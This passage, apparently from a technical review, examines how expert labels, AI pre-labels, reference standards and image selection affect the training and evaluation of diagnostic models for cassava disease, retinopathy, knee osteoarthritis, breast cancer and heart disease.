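The project had a way to collect those labels. According to CGIAR's project history, *PlantVillage Nuru*, the team built an online portal in November 2017 that notifies IITA scientists when a user receives a diagnosis. The scientists see the image, its location and a figure for the AI's accuracy. IITA's James Legg used the portal to contact a user in Cambodia and identified mosaic disease in a province where earlier reports of it were unconfirmed. The portal resembles the Ohio retraining loop in that experts check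 the model's output on field data. An expert who sees the app's answer first may be inclined to agree with it.

*Introduction to PlantVillage Nuru* (Mbilinyi and Mrisho, 2024), a set of slides for training users, explicitly tells them that their uploaded images help to improve the app, and asks them to use it online where possible. It also tells them to pick leaves that look unhealthy. This makes sense for finding disease, but it gives the developers a skewed sample, with too few healthy leaves and mild cases, and little from farms without a connection. Retraining on such images could repeat the original selection of severe symptoms. The 2020 article reported much higher accuracy on severe symptoms than on mild ones, and the 2024 slides still warn that mild infections are hard to identify.

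Sentient Media reports that the team behind KilimoAI, a Tanzanian app for crop diseases, also fine-tunes its model on images collected as farmers use the app. The app had reached 63,000 farmers by August 2025.

### New regions, varieties and phones

*Deep learning algorithms enable accurate identification of cassava varieties* (Malibiche, Nickas and colleagues, 2026) describes PlantVillage's Nuru as widely used by cassava farmers across Africa. China Daily (2026) reports that a farmer in Machakos, Kenya, photographed damaged maize leaves with a PlantVillage app and received a diagnosis of fall armyworm within 20 seconds. Wide use does not show how accurate the cassava model is in new places, but recent experiments on other crops give some idea of what can go wrong.

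The worst failures occur when developers train a model on laboratory photographs and then use it in fields. In *AgriPath* (2026), such models had an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and precision, with 100 as perfect) above 96 on laboratory images and below 7 on field images. Models trained on field images reached up to 78.8 in the field. *TinyCNN* (2026) reports that one network's accuracy fell from 99.77% on PlantVillage's public collection of laboratory photographs to 28.57% on 252 images from another collection. Maps of the image areas that influenced the answers suggested that the networks had partly learned the plain laboratory backgrounds. Nuru's makers avoided this fault by training it on images from fields.

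Models can still perform worse when moved from one set of leaf images to another. *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (2026) tested 14 networks, trained on 1,366 leaves from public sources, on 180 images from a commercial orchard. Twelve did worse on the orchard images, and F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.21 across all 14. Fine-tuning the whole network on local images raised the best model's score to 0.93. Retraining only the part that turns features into a diagnosis was rarely enough. This is good evidence that local labels can repair a model for one orchard, though another orchard may need its own labels.

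Differences between cassava varieties can also mislead a disease model, because a network can tell varieties apart. Malibiche and colleagues trained one to distinguish three varieties by their leaves, and it was right at least 98% of the time. But they photographed each variety in a separate field, and one in a different growing zone, so they acknowledge that the network may have partly learned to recognise the zone. A disease model could similarly learn to recognise a variety or farm instead of brown streak if most of its images of the disease came from that variety or farm. In the 2019 field test of Nuru's model, the leaves for each disease came from a single variety where possible, so the test gives little indication of how well the model would work on other varieties.

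Better tests use images from places that supplied no training images. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025) uses 223,073 expert-labelled images of cucumber, tomato and eggplant leaves from 23 fields, with different fields for training and testing. Where that was impossible, the test images came from a different season. *Lightweight Vision Transformer Compression for On-Device Plant Disease Detection* (2026) goes further with chilli leaves from southern India. Its training, validation and first test images come from three different villages, and a second test set of 760 images comes from two more villages and three phones not used for the other images. This second test is close to what happens when a new user installs an app, but it cannot separate the effect of the village from that of the phone. That would require photographing the same leaves with old and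 new phones.

Mbilinyi and Mrisho recommend a simpler check to anyone equipping a team with Nuru: test the phones before placing a bulk order.

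## Retinal and knee images: expert disagreement and the effect of AI suggestions

A virus test could show where the experts were wrong about cassava leaves. For most medical images, no such test is available at a reasonable cost, so developers treat an expert's reading as the truth. The simplest way to check these labels is to ask a second expert.

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, affects about a fifth of people with diabetes and can blind them. Screening programmes photograph the retina and grade the disease by the number and type of lesions. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) had three senior retina specialists separately mark every lesion on the same 51 photographs. The specialists marked four types: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels that look like red dots), haemorrhages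 (small bleeds, also red), hard exudates (yellowish deposits) and cotton-wool spots (pale, fluffy patches).

On average, 38% of the lesions that one specialist marked did not appear in either colleague's markings. One of the three, S1, marked as many lesions as the other two combined, and about four times as many haemorrhages per image as either. S1 had more often switched on a contrast filter that makes red lesions stand out. The marking tool also opened with a brush 10 pixels wide, and many of the marked lesions were exactly that wide. Part of the disagreement therefore came from software settings and had little to do with medical judgement.

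Interviews afterwards showed that two of the specialists had marked several specks of dust on the camera lens as microaneurysms. Dust stays in the same place from one patient to the next, so the researchers searched for dots at identical coordinates in different patients' images. They found 1,767 specks that could be mistaken for microaneurysms in 638 images from the same collection. A model trained on such labels could learn to report dust as a sign of early disease.

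### Two measures of overlap

The group measured agreement as the area two specialists both marked divided by the area at least one of them marked, so 1 means identical markings and 0 means no overlap. The average was 0.16 over everything the specialists marked and 0.47 over only the lesions that both specialists in a pair had found. The first figure reflects both missed lesions and imprecise outlines, while the second reflects only the outlines.

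Even 0.47 understates how well the specialists agreed. When two of them marked the same lesion, the centres of their marks were typically about a third of a lesion's diameter apart. Two equal circles with that offset have an overlap of only 0.41, even though both mark the same lesion. For lesions a dozen pixels wide, the measure mostly reflects how steadily people draw. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also count how many lesions a model finds.

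The researchers' own simple model scored 0.43 against the collection's published labels, far above the 0.16 between specialists. The published labels began as another model's pre-labels, which experts then corrected, and this probably made them easier for the researchers' model to match. The higher score therefore does not mean that the model identifies lesions better than the specialists do.

The specialists also disagreed about what to call the lesions. When two of them marked the same red lesion, they gave it the same name only 51% of the time. S1 called most red lesions haemorrhages, and the other two called most of them microaneurysms. The grading rules count haemorrhages, so this affects the diagnosis. When the researchers applied the rules mechanically to S1's markings, 31 of the 45 images with mild or moderate disease got too severe a grade.

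Yet the same specialists had agreed well when they graded each photograph directly. Their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.74 for the grades computed from their markings. Nearly three-quarters of the images showed mild disease, which left less room for disagreement. Still, a developer who only needs a grade for each eye will probably get more consistent labels by asking specialists for the grade than by asking them to mark every lesion.

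### The same task with AI pre-labels

In a second phase, three readers worked on 16 of the photographs again, this time starting from a model's pre-labels. They deleted marks they thought wrong and drew in lesions the model had missed. The overlap over everything marked was 0.71. This should be compared with 0.16 rather than 0.47, which leaves out the lesions that only one person found.

The readers changed very little of what the model proposed. Of the proposed lesions, 9% were removed by at least one reader, and the rest were kept by all of them. Of the marks they kept, the readers adjusted the outlines of 4 and left 444 as the model had drawn them. When two readers accept the same mark unchanged, their outlines overlap perfectly, so much of the rise in agreement comes from readers keeping the same model-drawn outline.

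The group of specialists also changed between phases. S1 took part in both, but two junior specialists replaced the other two senior ones, who were unavailable. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the improvement but doubt that it explains most of it.

Higher agreement does not show that the labels were more accurate. Microaneurysms are the clearest example. Without pre-labels, all three specialists found the same microaneurysm only 10% of the time. With pre-labels, their agreement on which microaneurysms were present rose from 0.37 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's marks may have been right and the specialists recognised this, or the specialists may have found it hard to dispute a faint red dot once the model had circled it. Either could produce the same score, and nobody had an independent test of which dots were real microaneurysms.

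The readers did not accept all of the model's suggestions. The model was poor at cotton-wool spots, and at least one reader removed 13 of the 14 it proposed. S1 added 20 haemorrhages, doubling the number, as expected from the first phase. So the readers corrected obvious errors and kept some of their own habits. How often they would have accepted a plausible but false microaneurysm is unknown. To find out, Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues suggest giving annotators several versions of the pre-labels and comparing their corrections. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a retinal labelling system that always shows the AI's marks first, and it also leaves the rate of false confirmations, especially for microaneurysms, to future work.

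### Evidence that pre-labels do little harm

Pre-labels save experts a lot of time and may improve the labels. Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling*, tested them on CT scans of 57 injured patients with bleeding in the chest, abdomen or pelvis. A radiologist outlined the blood in each scan from scratch and also corrected a model's outline of it, with at least two weeks between the two. The median time was 602 seconds from scratch and 69 seconds with the pre-label. A second radiologist, who did not know where each outline came from, gave the corrected outlines an average of 8.4 out of 9, compared with 7.8 for both the outlines made from scratch and the model's uncorrected ones.

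This is better evidence than a rise in agreement, because someone judged the quality of the labels against the scans. But only one person corrected the labels and only one graded them. In one scan, the grader wrongly attributed an omission to the machine when the first radiologist had left out part of a bleed. The task also differs from marking microaneurysms. A large pool of blood is hard to outline but usually easy to see, so a reader can tell when the pre-label is badly wrong.

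Another check is to have the same people label cases with and without the AI's draft. Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Digital Registrar*, using written pathology reports instead of images. Two pathologists corrected an AI's summaries of 893 reports and also labelled 196 of those reports without seeing the summaries. Their agreement with each other differed by only 0.015 on average between the two conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

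Chow and colleagues conclude that the drafts did not systematically anchor the pathologists, or pull their answers towards the AI's. The result makes strong anchoring less likely, since two people who rely on the same draft should agree more, but it does not rule anchoring out. Two pathologists who would both have given the right answer alone could both accept a wrong one from the draft, and they would then agree in both conditions. A stronger test would compare each pathologist's answers with and without the draft and check the changed ones against the report.

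### How a faulty reference misleads

The reference standard for a test usually consists of expert readings too, and its errors change the scores. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer for 95% of images, the reference is right for 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 images:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Model wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
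| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The model is marked correct when it matches the reference, whether both are right or both are wrong. They match on 855 + 5 = 860 images, so the model scores 86%. Of its 140 apparent errors, 95 are errors in the reference. A perfect model would score 90% against this reference.

If the errors are always unrelated, the better model still scores higher, so the maker would choose the right version. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 82%, and a true gain of 5 points would appear as a gain of 4.

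Scores become misleading when a model and the reference make the same mistakes, as in the cassava example. A model that copies this reference exactly scores 100% but is right only 90% of the time. A model that gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong scores 80% plus 0.2 points for every image that the reference also gets wrong. If the reference shares more than 30 of those errors, this model scores higher than the one that is right 95% of the time.

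Retraining on more labels from the experts who supplied the reference can therefore raise the score by teaching the model their mistakes.

### Knee X-rays scored against two references

A study of knee X-rays shows how much a conclusion can depend on who supplies the answers. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested whether AI helps people without medical training to label images, which some developers see as a cheap alternative to using doctors. In the study, 51 Hungarian secondary-school students aged 15 to 18 checked 50 X-rays for osteoarthritis twice, 28 days apart, once alone and once with an AI model. About half used the AI in the first session and the rest in the second.

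The X-rays and their original labels came from a public repository. Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe), and grade 1 means the signs are doubtful. In the original labels, 25 of the 50 knees were grade 0, 25 were grade 2 or higher, and none was grade 1. The researchers had trained the model on other labels from the same repository, and they chose the 50 images so that the model would be right on 35.

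The students matched the repository's labels 60.4% of the time alone and 65.3% with the AI, a statistically significant gain. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the old labels or the AI's answers. They put 23 of the 50 knees in the doubtful grade. On the other 27, the students' accuracy was 78.4% alone and 80.8% with the AI. This difference was not significant in the main statistical test (p = 0.178) but was narrowly significant in two secondary tests (p = 0.037 and p = 0.046), so the AI may still have helped a little.

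The panel judged 21 of the 27 knees to be diseased, so anyone who called every knee diseased would have scored 77.8%. The jump from about 60% to 78% therefore does not mean that the students were better than they had seemed.

On the same 27 images, the gain was also not significant when the students were scored against the repository's own labels (p = 0.087), so the panel's corrections of wrong labels were not the main reason it shrank. Most of the gain had come from the 23 doubtful knees, where seeing the AI's answer raised the students' scores against the repository's labels by 7.7 points, compared with 2.5 points on the others. The AI had learned how the repository settled borderline cases, and the students picked this up from its answers. The panel could not decide whether those answers were medically right.

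Baltay and colleagues also rescored all 50 images twice, counting the doubtful knees first as healthy and then as diseased. The AI had no measurable effect in the first rescoring and a small, non-significant effect in the second.

On two of the X-rays, the repository and the AI both labelled the knee healthy, but the panel found disease. Students followed the AI on these knees in 51 answers. Those answers counted as sensible use of a correct suggestion under the repository's labels, but as accepting a missed diagnosis under the panel's.

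The panel's grades may be no closer to the truth than the repository's. Before its members met to discuss the images, they agreed poorly. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the choice between healthy and diseased. (If two readers agree on 70% of images and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.4, because they gained 20 of the 50 points available above chance.) They also gave higher grades than the repository on average, so they may have been stricter. Baltay and colleagues claim only that the apparent benefit depended on which of the two sets of expert answers was used.

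### Double reading and adjudication

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is adjudication, in which two experts read each image independently and a third settles their disagreements. If each reader is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%. They will disagree on the other 18%, which are the only images the third expert has to read. If that expert is also right 90% of the time, the final labels are 97.2% accurate.

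In practice, readers tend to make errors on the same images, because some images are hard for everyone. Suppose two readers are each right 90% of the time overall, but a tenth of the images are so unclear that they can only guess between two labels. Both readers will then be wrong on about 2.8% of images, nearly three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The adjudicator will never see these images, because the readers agree on them. If all the readers share a mistaken rule, double reading finds none of the resulting errors.

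Adjudication also fails when the image lacks the information needed to decide. S1 and one of the other retina specialists reviewed the red lesions they had named differently and could not agree, even with S1's contrast filter turned off. The accepted way to tell a microaneurysm from a small haemorrhage is to inject a dye and photograph the vessels again. On the knee panel, images with identical grades from the three readers sometimes received different final grades because the discussion followed no fixed rule.

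None of these groups compared adjudicated labels with an independent test for the disease, so the case for double reading still rests largely on the arithmetic. The arithmetic is persuasive for errors caused by lapses of attention, but much less so for errors caused by beliefs the readers share. The first two readings are still worth keeping after adjudication because they show which cases were difficult.

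### Labelling before the AI's answer appears

In the AI session of the knee study, students gave a first diagnosis before they saw the model's answer, so that answer could not anchor the first diagnosis. The first diagnoses were 60.4% accurate, the same as the diagnoses in the session without AI. Students could change their diagnosis after seeing the model's answer. Judged by the repository's labels, they changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones. On the 27 clear images judged by the panel, the numbers were 61 and 40.

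This design showed which way the AI changed people's answers. It does not show that deciding first makes people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, because no group saw the AI's answer from the start. A hospital could still use the same procedure to collect two labels per image, one of them uninfluenced by the AI.

Working from scratch is slower, however, and took almost nine times as long in the CT study. A reasonable compromise is to use pre-labels for the training images but not for the test images. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* took this approach. Two experienced radiologists outlined the tumours in the test scans from scratch and resolved differences by consensus, while trainees and radiologists corrected AI outlines for the training scans. A test set like this could reveal any errors that the pre-labels introduced, but it would miss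 those the two radiologists made on their own.

### Keeping uncertain cases uncertain

When readers have to label a doubtful image yes or no, the resulting label looks as certain as any other. A developer can instead keep a separate "uncertain" label, or record that two of three readers saw disease and train the model to give an intermediate score.

When an image cannot support a distinction between two types of lesion, it is sometimes better to combine them. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues recommend grouping microaneurysms and haemorrhages as red lesions wherever a colour photograph is the only evidence. All three specialists in their study found 52% of the lesions in this combined class, compared with 10% of microaneurysms and 35% of haemorrhages when counted separately.

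Uncertain labels have to be treated the same way in training and testing. The benchmark by Ma and colleagues includes a large public set of chest X-rays whose training labels can be "uncertain". Following standard practice, they counted these as negative. In the test set, which eight radiologists had read, they counted "uncertain but likely" as positive. An X-ray that a radiologist thinks probably shows disease could therefore be labelled healthy in training and diseased in testing.

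Leaving uncertain cases out of a test makes it easier and less like clinical work, where patients with borderline images still need an answer. The knee study suggests it is more informative to report the result three ways, with those cases left out, counted as healthy, and counted as diseased. If the conclusion differs among the three, then it depends on how people settle borderline cases.

### Searching for wrong labels automatically

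Expert time is scarce, so several groups use a model to choose which labels most need a second look. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) first trains a network on all the labels, including the wrong ones. It then uses the network's features to estimate where images of each class usually lie, giving little weight to outliers. It flags an image if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class as under its labeled class.

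To test this, the researchers deliberately changed 5% of the labels at random in four collections:

| Images | Share of wrong labels found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 90.7% | 96.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Retinal photographs | 46.9% | 32.2% |
| Breast images | 7.4% | 28.6% |

Cleanlab, a widely used older tool, found only 42.3% of the wrong labels on the chest X-rays. The new method may have done poorly on breast images because the collection had only 546 training images.

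In a further experiment, the group changed 10% of the labels in the chest X-ray collection, deleted every image that the method flagged, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model made 33.8% fewer errors on correctly labelled test images. Deleting flagged images would be riskier for the retinal photographs, because about two-thirds of those flagged were correctly labelled. Some of these are probably unusual or difficult images, which a model needs in its training data. Sending flagged images back to an expert avoids losing them, but the expert should not see the model's answer.

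### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Other methods keep the labels and change the training so that wrong labels do less damage. *LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) gives each training image a trust value between 0 and 1. The training target mixes the image's label with the network's current prediction, and the trust value sets the label's share.

The trust value changes during training according to how surprising the label is. Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the label. Suppose the network gives disease a probability of 0.9 and no disease 0.1. Its average surprise, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.33. A "disease" label has a surprise of 0.11, which is below average, so trust rises. A "no disease" label has a surprise of 2.30, which is above average, so trust falls. After five passes through the data, the method sorts the images into three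 groups by trust. It replaces only the labels in the lowest group with the network's predictions. It keeps the labels in the middle group because those images may be ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

With half the labels wrong at random, the new method raised average accuracy at the end of training on ten medical collections to 80.2%, from 58.8% with ordinary training. Most of this gain came from preventing the network from memorising wrong labels late in training. If each training run could have been stopped at its most accurate point, ordinary training would have averaged 81.9% and the new method 83.8%. When only 10% of labels were wrong, the method lowered final accuracy on one collection, of bowel tissue, from 95.4% to 91.5%.

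Random errors are the easy case, and Ma and colleagues tested ten older methods on real ones as well. One of these, co-teaching, trains two networks side by side. Each picks out the images whose labels it finds least surprising and passes them to the other to learn from. Another, symmetric cross-entropy, changes the penalty for disagreeing with a label so that the network is less inclined to fit wrong ones. The table shows accuracy at the end of training:

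| Training labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Symmetric cross-entropy | Methods that beat ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue, half the labels changed to plausible wrong ones | 56.5% | 86.5% | 56.2% | 6 of 10 |
| Retinal photographs from community screening | 46.4% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 4 of 10 |
| A larger retinal collection | 65.6% | 62.4% | 65.9% | 2 of 10 |
| Chest X-rays, labelled by software from written reports | 37.1% | 35.3% | 40.5% | 2 of 10 |

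The community screening set most closely resembles a retraining project. Its training labels came from local health workers and its test labels from an expert consensus. On this dataset, ordinary training reached 59.4% when Ma and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop, better than any of the ten methods. The validation labels were good enough to choose the stopping point, even though they contained the same kinds of error as the training labels. A developer should probably try early stopping before anything more elaborate.

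Co-teaching failed on the real errors partly because some diseases are rare. A network learns common classes first, so it initially fits correct labels for rare classes as poorly as wrong labels. On a collection of skin lesions with a fifth of the labels wrong, co-teaching soon discarded every correctly labelled image from two of the rare classes, and its accuracy on them was zero. On the community retinal photographs, it failed completely on the two most severe grades of disease. Another method, DISC, was right almost exclusively on healthy eyes. Its overall accuracy of 45.2% doesn't show this, so a maker who looked only at that number could release a model that misses the patients most in need of treatment.

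### Errors that follow a rule

The search methods and most of the tolerant training methods depend on wrong labels looking out of place. If an expert makes the same mistake every time, the network learns it as part of the pattern, and the correct labels may look suspicious instead. Moturu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can assign high confidence to a wrong label when the same systematic error recurs throughout the data, and they expect the risk to be greater for rare diseases and under-represented patients. Like Chaudhry and colleagues, they tested their methods only on random errors.

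A model trained on faulty labels may not reproduce every fault. The knee panel found disease in five X-rays that were labelled healthy in the repository, and the model trained on those labels had also classified three of the five as diseased. A list of cases where a model's output differs from its labels can therefore help find labelling errors. But on the 28 images where the panel's grade differed from the repository's label, including the doubtful ones, the model's output matched the repository's label on 17.

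People usually find systematic errors by using information that the labels do not contain. The retinal researchers found the dust because it appeared at the same coordinates in different patients, and a dye test could show which red dots are haemorrhages. Readers from another hospital may also help if they trained under different rules. The model is a much weaker check on labels that began as its own pre-labels, because it is likely to miss the mistakes that the readers accepted, and repeated retraining can then entrench them.

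## Breast tissue and retinal screening: retraining on selected images

A model can learn the wrong patterns from correctly labelled images if those images differ systematically from the ones it is used on. This problem is called selection bias. Retraining projects are prone to it because experts have time to label only a small share of the images, and either a person or the model itself has to select them.

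### Adding the images the model got wrong

One way to select images for retraining is to collect those the model got wrong. *Towards Human-AI Collaboration System for the Detection of Invasive Ductal Carcinoma* (Han, Eldaly and Oyelere, 2025) describes a system that does this for the most common type of breast cancer. Its network classifies squares of tissue, 50 pixels wide, cut from images of microscope slides. A pathologist reviews each classification. If the pathologist agrees, it becomes the diagnosis. If not, the pathologist corrects the label, the system adds the image to the training set, and the network can be retrained.

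The first version classified 93.65% of its test images correctly, with 107 false positives and 351 false negatives. (These counts imply 7,218 test images, although the group describes a test set of 8,400.) To test the feedback loop, Han and colleagues added 40 of these errors, 20 of each kind, to the training set and retrained the network. They did this four times with different errors. The retrained versions classified 28, 34, 31 and 30 of the 40 added images correctly, or 70% to 85%.

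The group concludes that the feedback improved the model's accuracy in general, but their test can't show that. They write that they tested each retrained version on the 40 images they had just added to its training set, so a network that had memorised those images would pass. In a diagram caption, they call the 40 images new. Testing on new images would be better, but the old version's 0% would still come entirely from how the group picked them.

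Almost any other model would score above 0% on images chosen from the first network's errors. Suppose the group had trained the same network again on the original images, with a different random start and no corrections. Two such networks usually have similar accuracy but disagree on some borderline images. If the second network also made 458 errors, and shared half of them with the first, it would be right on about half of the chosen images. Its overall accuracy would still be 93.65%, because it would get 229 images wrong that the first network got right.

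### What a fair test counts

A negative flip is an image that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips. Han and colleagues measured only positive flips, since an image that the old version got wrong cannot be a negative flip.

Negative flips could easily cancel the gain. Across the four experiments, the retrained versions corrected 77% of the chosen errors. If they corrected the same share of all 458 errors, they would fix about 350 images. The old version was right on 6,760 images, so getting about 5% of those wrong would cancel the whole gain. Han and colleagues do not report overall accuracy after retraining.

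Accuracy alone can also hide negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, retrained networks on growing sets of everyday photographs. Accuracy rose throughout, while negative flips became rarer on a collection with 10 classes but more common on one with 100. They also became more common when some classes had few training images, as rare diseases do. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), they are most likely when an update adds new classes. A clinic that has learned to trust a model on a certain kind of case may make a serious mistake because of such a flip, even if the new version is better on average.

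A fair test would run both versions on the same new images, drawn at random from those the model processes in use, excluding patients whose images were used in training. What remains of the old test set is not suitable because the group moved 40 of the old version's errors out of it. The old version's accuracy on the rest was 94.2%, so a new version that was no better would appear to have gained half a percentage point.

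The group made two altered copies of each original breast image, by rotating it or zooming in, before dividing the copies into training and test sets. If they divided them at random, about 70% of the test images had the other copy of the same original in the training set, and even the 93.65% is probably too high.

It would also help to retrain a third version with 40 randomly chosen images instead of the 40 errors. Forty images are 0.2% of the 19,600 in the training set, so the comparison might well show no difference in overall accuracy.

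### Letting the model choose

In active learning, the model selects the unlabelled images likely to improve it most, usually those for which its predictions are least certain, and experts label only these. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* tests this at the National Medical Center in Seoul, where two ophthalmologists had time to label eight rounds of 50 retinal photographs. The model draws boxes around signs of diabetic retinopathy. It started with 81 labelled photographs and ended with 481, all those available outside the test set.

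The researchers compared four ways of choosing each batch of 50:

- Random choice.
- Lowest confidence, which takes the photographs where the model's average confidence in its boxes is lowest.
- A hybrid, which takes 35 photographs by lowest confidence and 15 at random from the rest.
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model ten times with random parts of the network switched off, and favours photographs where its confidence is low and its answers vary.

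The table gives the mean average precision over three runs. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the lesions with fewer false boxes.

| Labelled photographs | Random | Lowest confidence | Hybrid | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 131 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 231 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 331 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
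| 431 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 481 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Choosing photographs at random was clearly the best method after the first round. A model trained on 81 photographs is so poor that its confidence means little, and two of the methods that relied on this confidence scored slightly lower with 50 extra photographs than without them. The researchers recommend starting with random choice and switching to the other methods once the model has improved.

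The evidence for switching is weak. The hybrid's lead over random choice at 431 photographs was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). By then each method had used 350 of the 400 photographs in the pool, so any two training sets differed by at most 50 photographs. Scores also varied a lot by chance in training. At the end, when every run used the same 481 photographs, the scores still had a standard deviation of 0.07, larger than the hybrid's lead of 0.04. All the photographs came from one camera at one hospital.

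Confidence is also a poor way to find the cases a model misses completely. Average confidence is the total confidence across all boxes divided by the number of boxes, so it is undefined for a photograph in which the model finds nothing. These photographs include every diseased eye in which the model missed all the lesions. The 15 random picks give an expert some chance of seeing such photographs.

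Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues (2025), in *Physician-in-the-Loop Active Learning in Radiology Artificial Intelligence Workflows*, cite studies in which labelling 5% to 50% of a collection gave about the same accuracy as labelling all of it, but they knew of few or no commercial radiology products that explicitly use active learning. Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025), in *nnActive*, trained more than 7,500 networks to outline structures in 3D scans. Every active learning method beat plain random choice, but none reliably beat random choice that ensured a fixed share of the picks contained a structure of interest.

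The same group has since found a method that generally beats random selection. In *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2026) spread two-thirds of the selections equally over the structures the model predicts, and add randomness that shrinks from round to round. The method came out ahead across 24 experimental settings, and the advantage carried over to four new collections. The task was outlining rather than diagnosis, so a screening programme can't assume the same saving. It also can't easily check whether active learning has saved any labels, because it would have to pay experts to label a second, randomly chosen set.

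### When experts read only the flagged images

Many clinics have no deliberate selection rule. Experts simply read the images that the model flags, and their readings become the new labels. Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 images, of which 500 show disease:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, read by experts | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
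| Not flagged, not read | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Disease is present in 5% of all the images but in 32% of the labelled ones. The labelled set excludes the 50 cases that the model missed, so retraining on it cannot teach the model to recognise them. The model wrongly classified all 950 healthy images in the set as diseased, so the set contains no ordinary healthy images either.

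The problem gets worse if the developer keeps only the corrected images, as in the breast-cancer system. Experts who read only flagged images can correct only false positives, so all 950 images in the new training data would be labelled healthy. A model fine-tuned on these alone could lower its error on them by calling every image healthy, and it might also forget what it learned earlier. Han and colleagues avoided this by adding equal numbers of false positives and false negatives to the original training set, but they could find the false negatives only because every test image already had a label.

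The labelled set is just as misleading when used for testing. The old model flagged every image in it, 450 diseased and 950 healthy, so its measured sensitivity is 100% and its measured specificity is 0%. Suppose a new version finds 480 of the 500 cases: 435 of the 450 that the old model flagged and 45 of the 50 that it missed. True sensitivity rises from 90% to 96%, but on the labelled set it appears to fall from 100% to 96.7%.

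Statisticians call this partial verification bias, and they have studied it in diagnostic tests since at least 1983. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) reanalyses a trial of a breast examination that shines light through the tissue. Only 88 of the trial's 900 patients had a biopsy.

The bias can be more harmful when doctors decide whom to test using information the model lacks. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from heart tracings (ECGs) which emergency patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The training data came from patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart examination. The models' AUCs were 0.74 to 0.77 among examined patients, but 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing, among patients who had no such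 testing.

The likely reason is that doctors rarely order the examination for someone with a normal tracing unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Examined patients with normal tracings are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and a model trained only on examined patients can learn that a normal tracing is a bad sign. The two sets of AUCs are not strictly comparable, because unexamined patients had no examination result and the group instead counted heart attacks, deaths and similar events within 30 days. But this difference cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained on forms of heart disease that are visible on a tracing reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 when judged by the same events.

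Something similar could happen with images. If women with clear mammograms have biopsies only when a doctor feels a lump, a model retrained on the mammograms of biopsied women might learn to treat a clear mammogram as suspicious.

### Auditing the images that were not flagged

The remedy is to have experts also read a random sample of the unflagged images. In the example, a 2% sample is 172 images, which adds 12% to the experts' work. Each sampled image represents 50 unflagged ones, so each missed case found counts as 50. In general, an image with a chance *p* of being read gets a weight of 1/*p*, which is called weighting by the chance of selection.

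On average, the sample contains one missed case, and the estimate then comes out exactly right. A single audit may be far off:

| Missed cases in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated missed cases | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 50 | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 100 | 82% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 150 or more | 75% or less |

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show the same problem in a hypothetical study of 500 patients. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have biopsies. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of those 40 have cancer, 87% if one does, and 100% if none does. Weighting removes the bias on average, but it can't make up for having found so few cases.

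If the experts also read a 20% sample of the unflagged images, they would find about ten missed cases, and the estimated sensitivity would nearly always fall between 85% and 95%. They would have to read 1,720 extra images, which would more than double their work.

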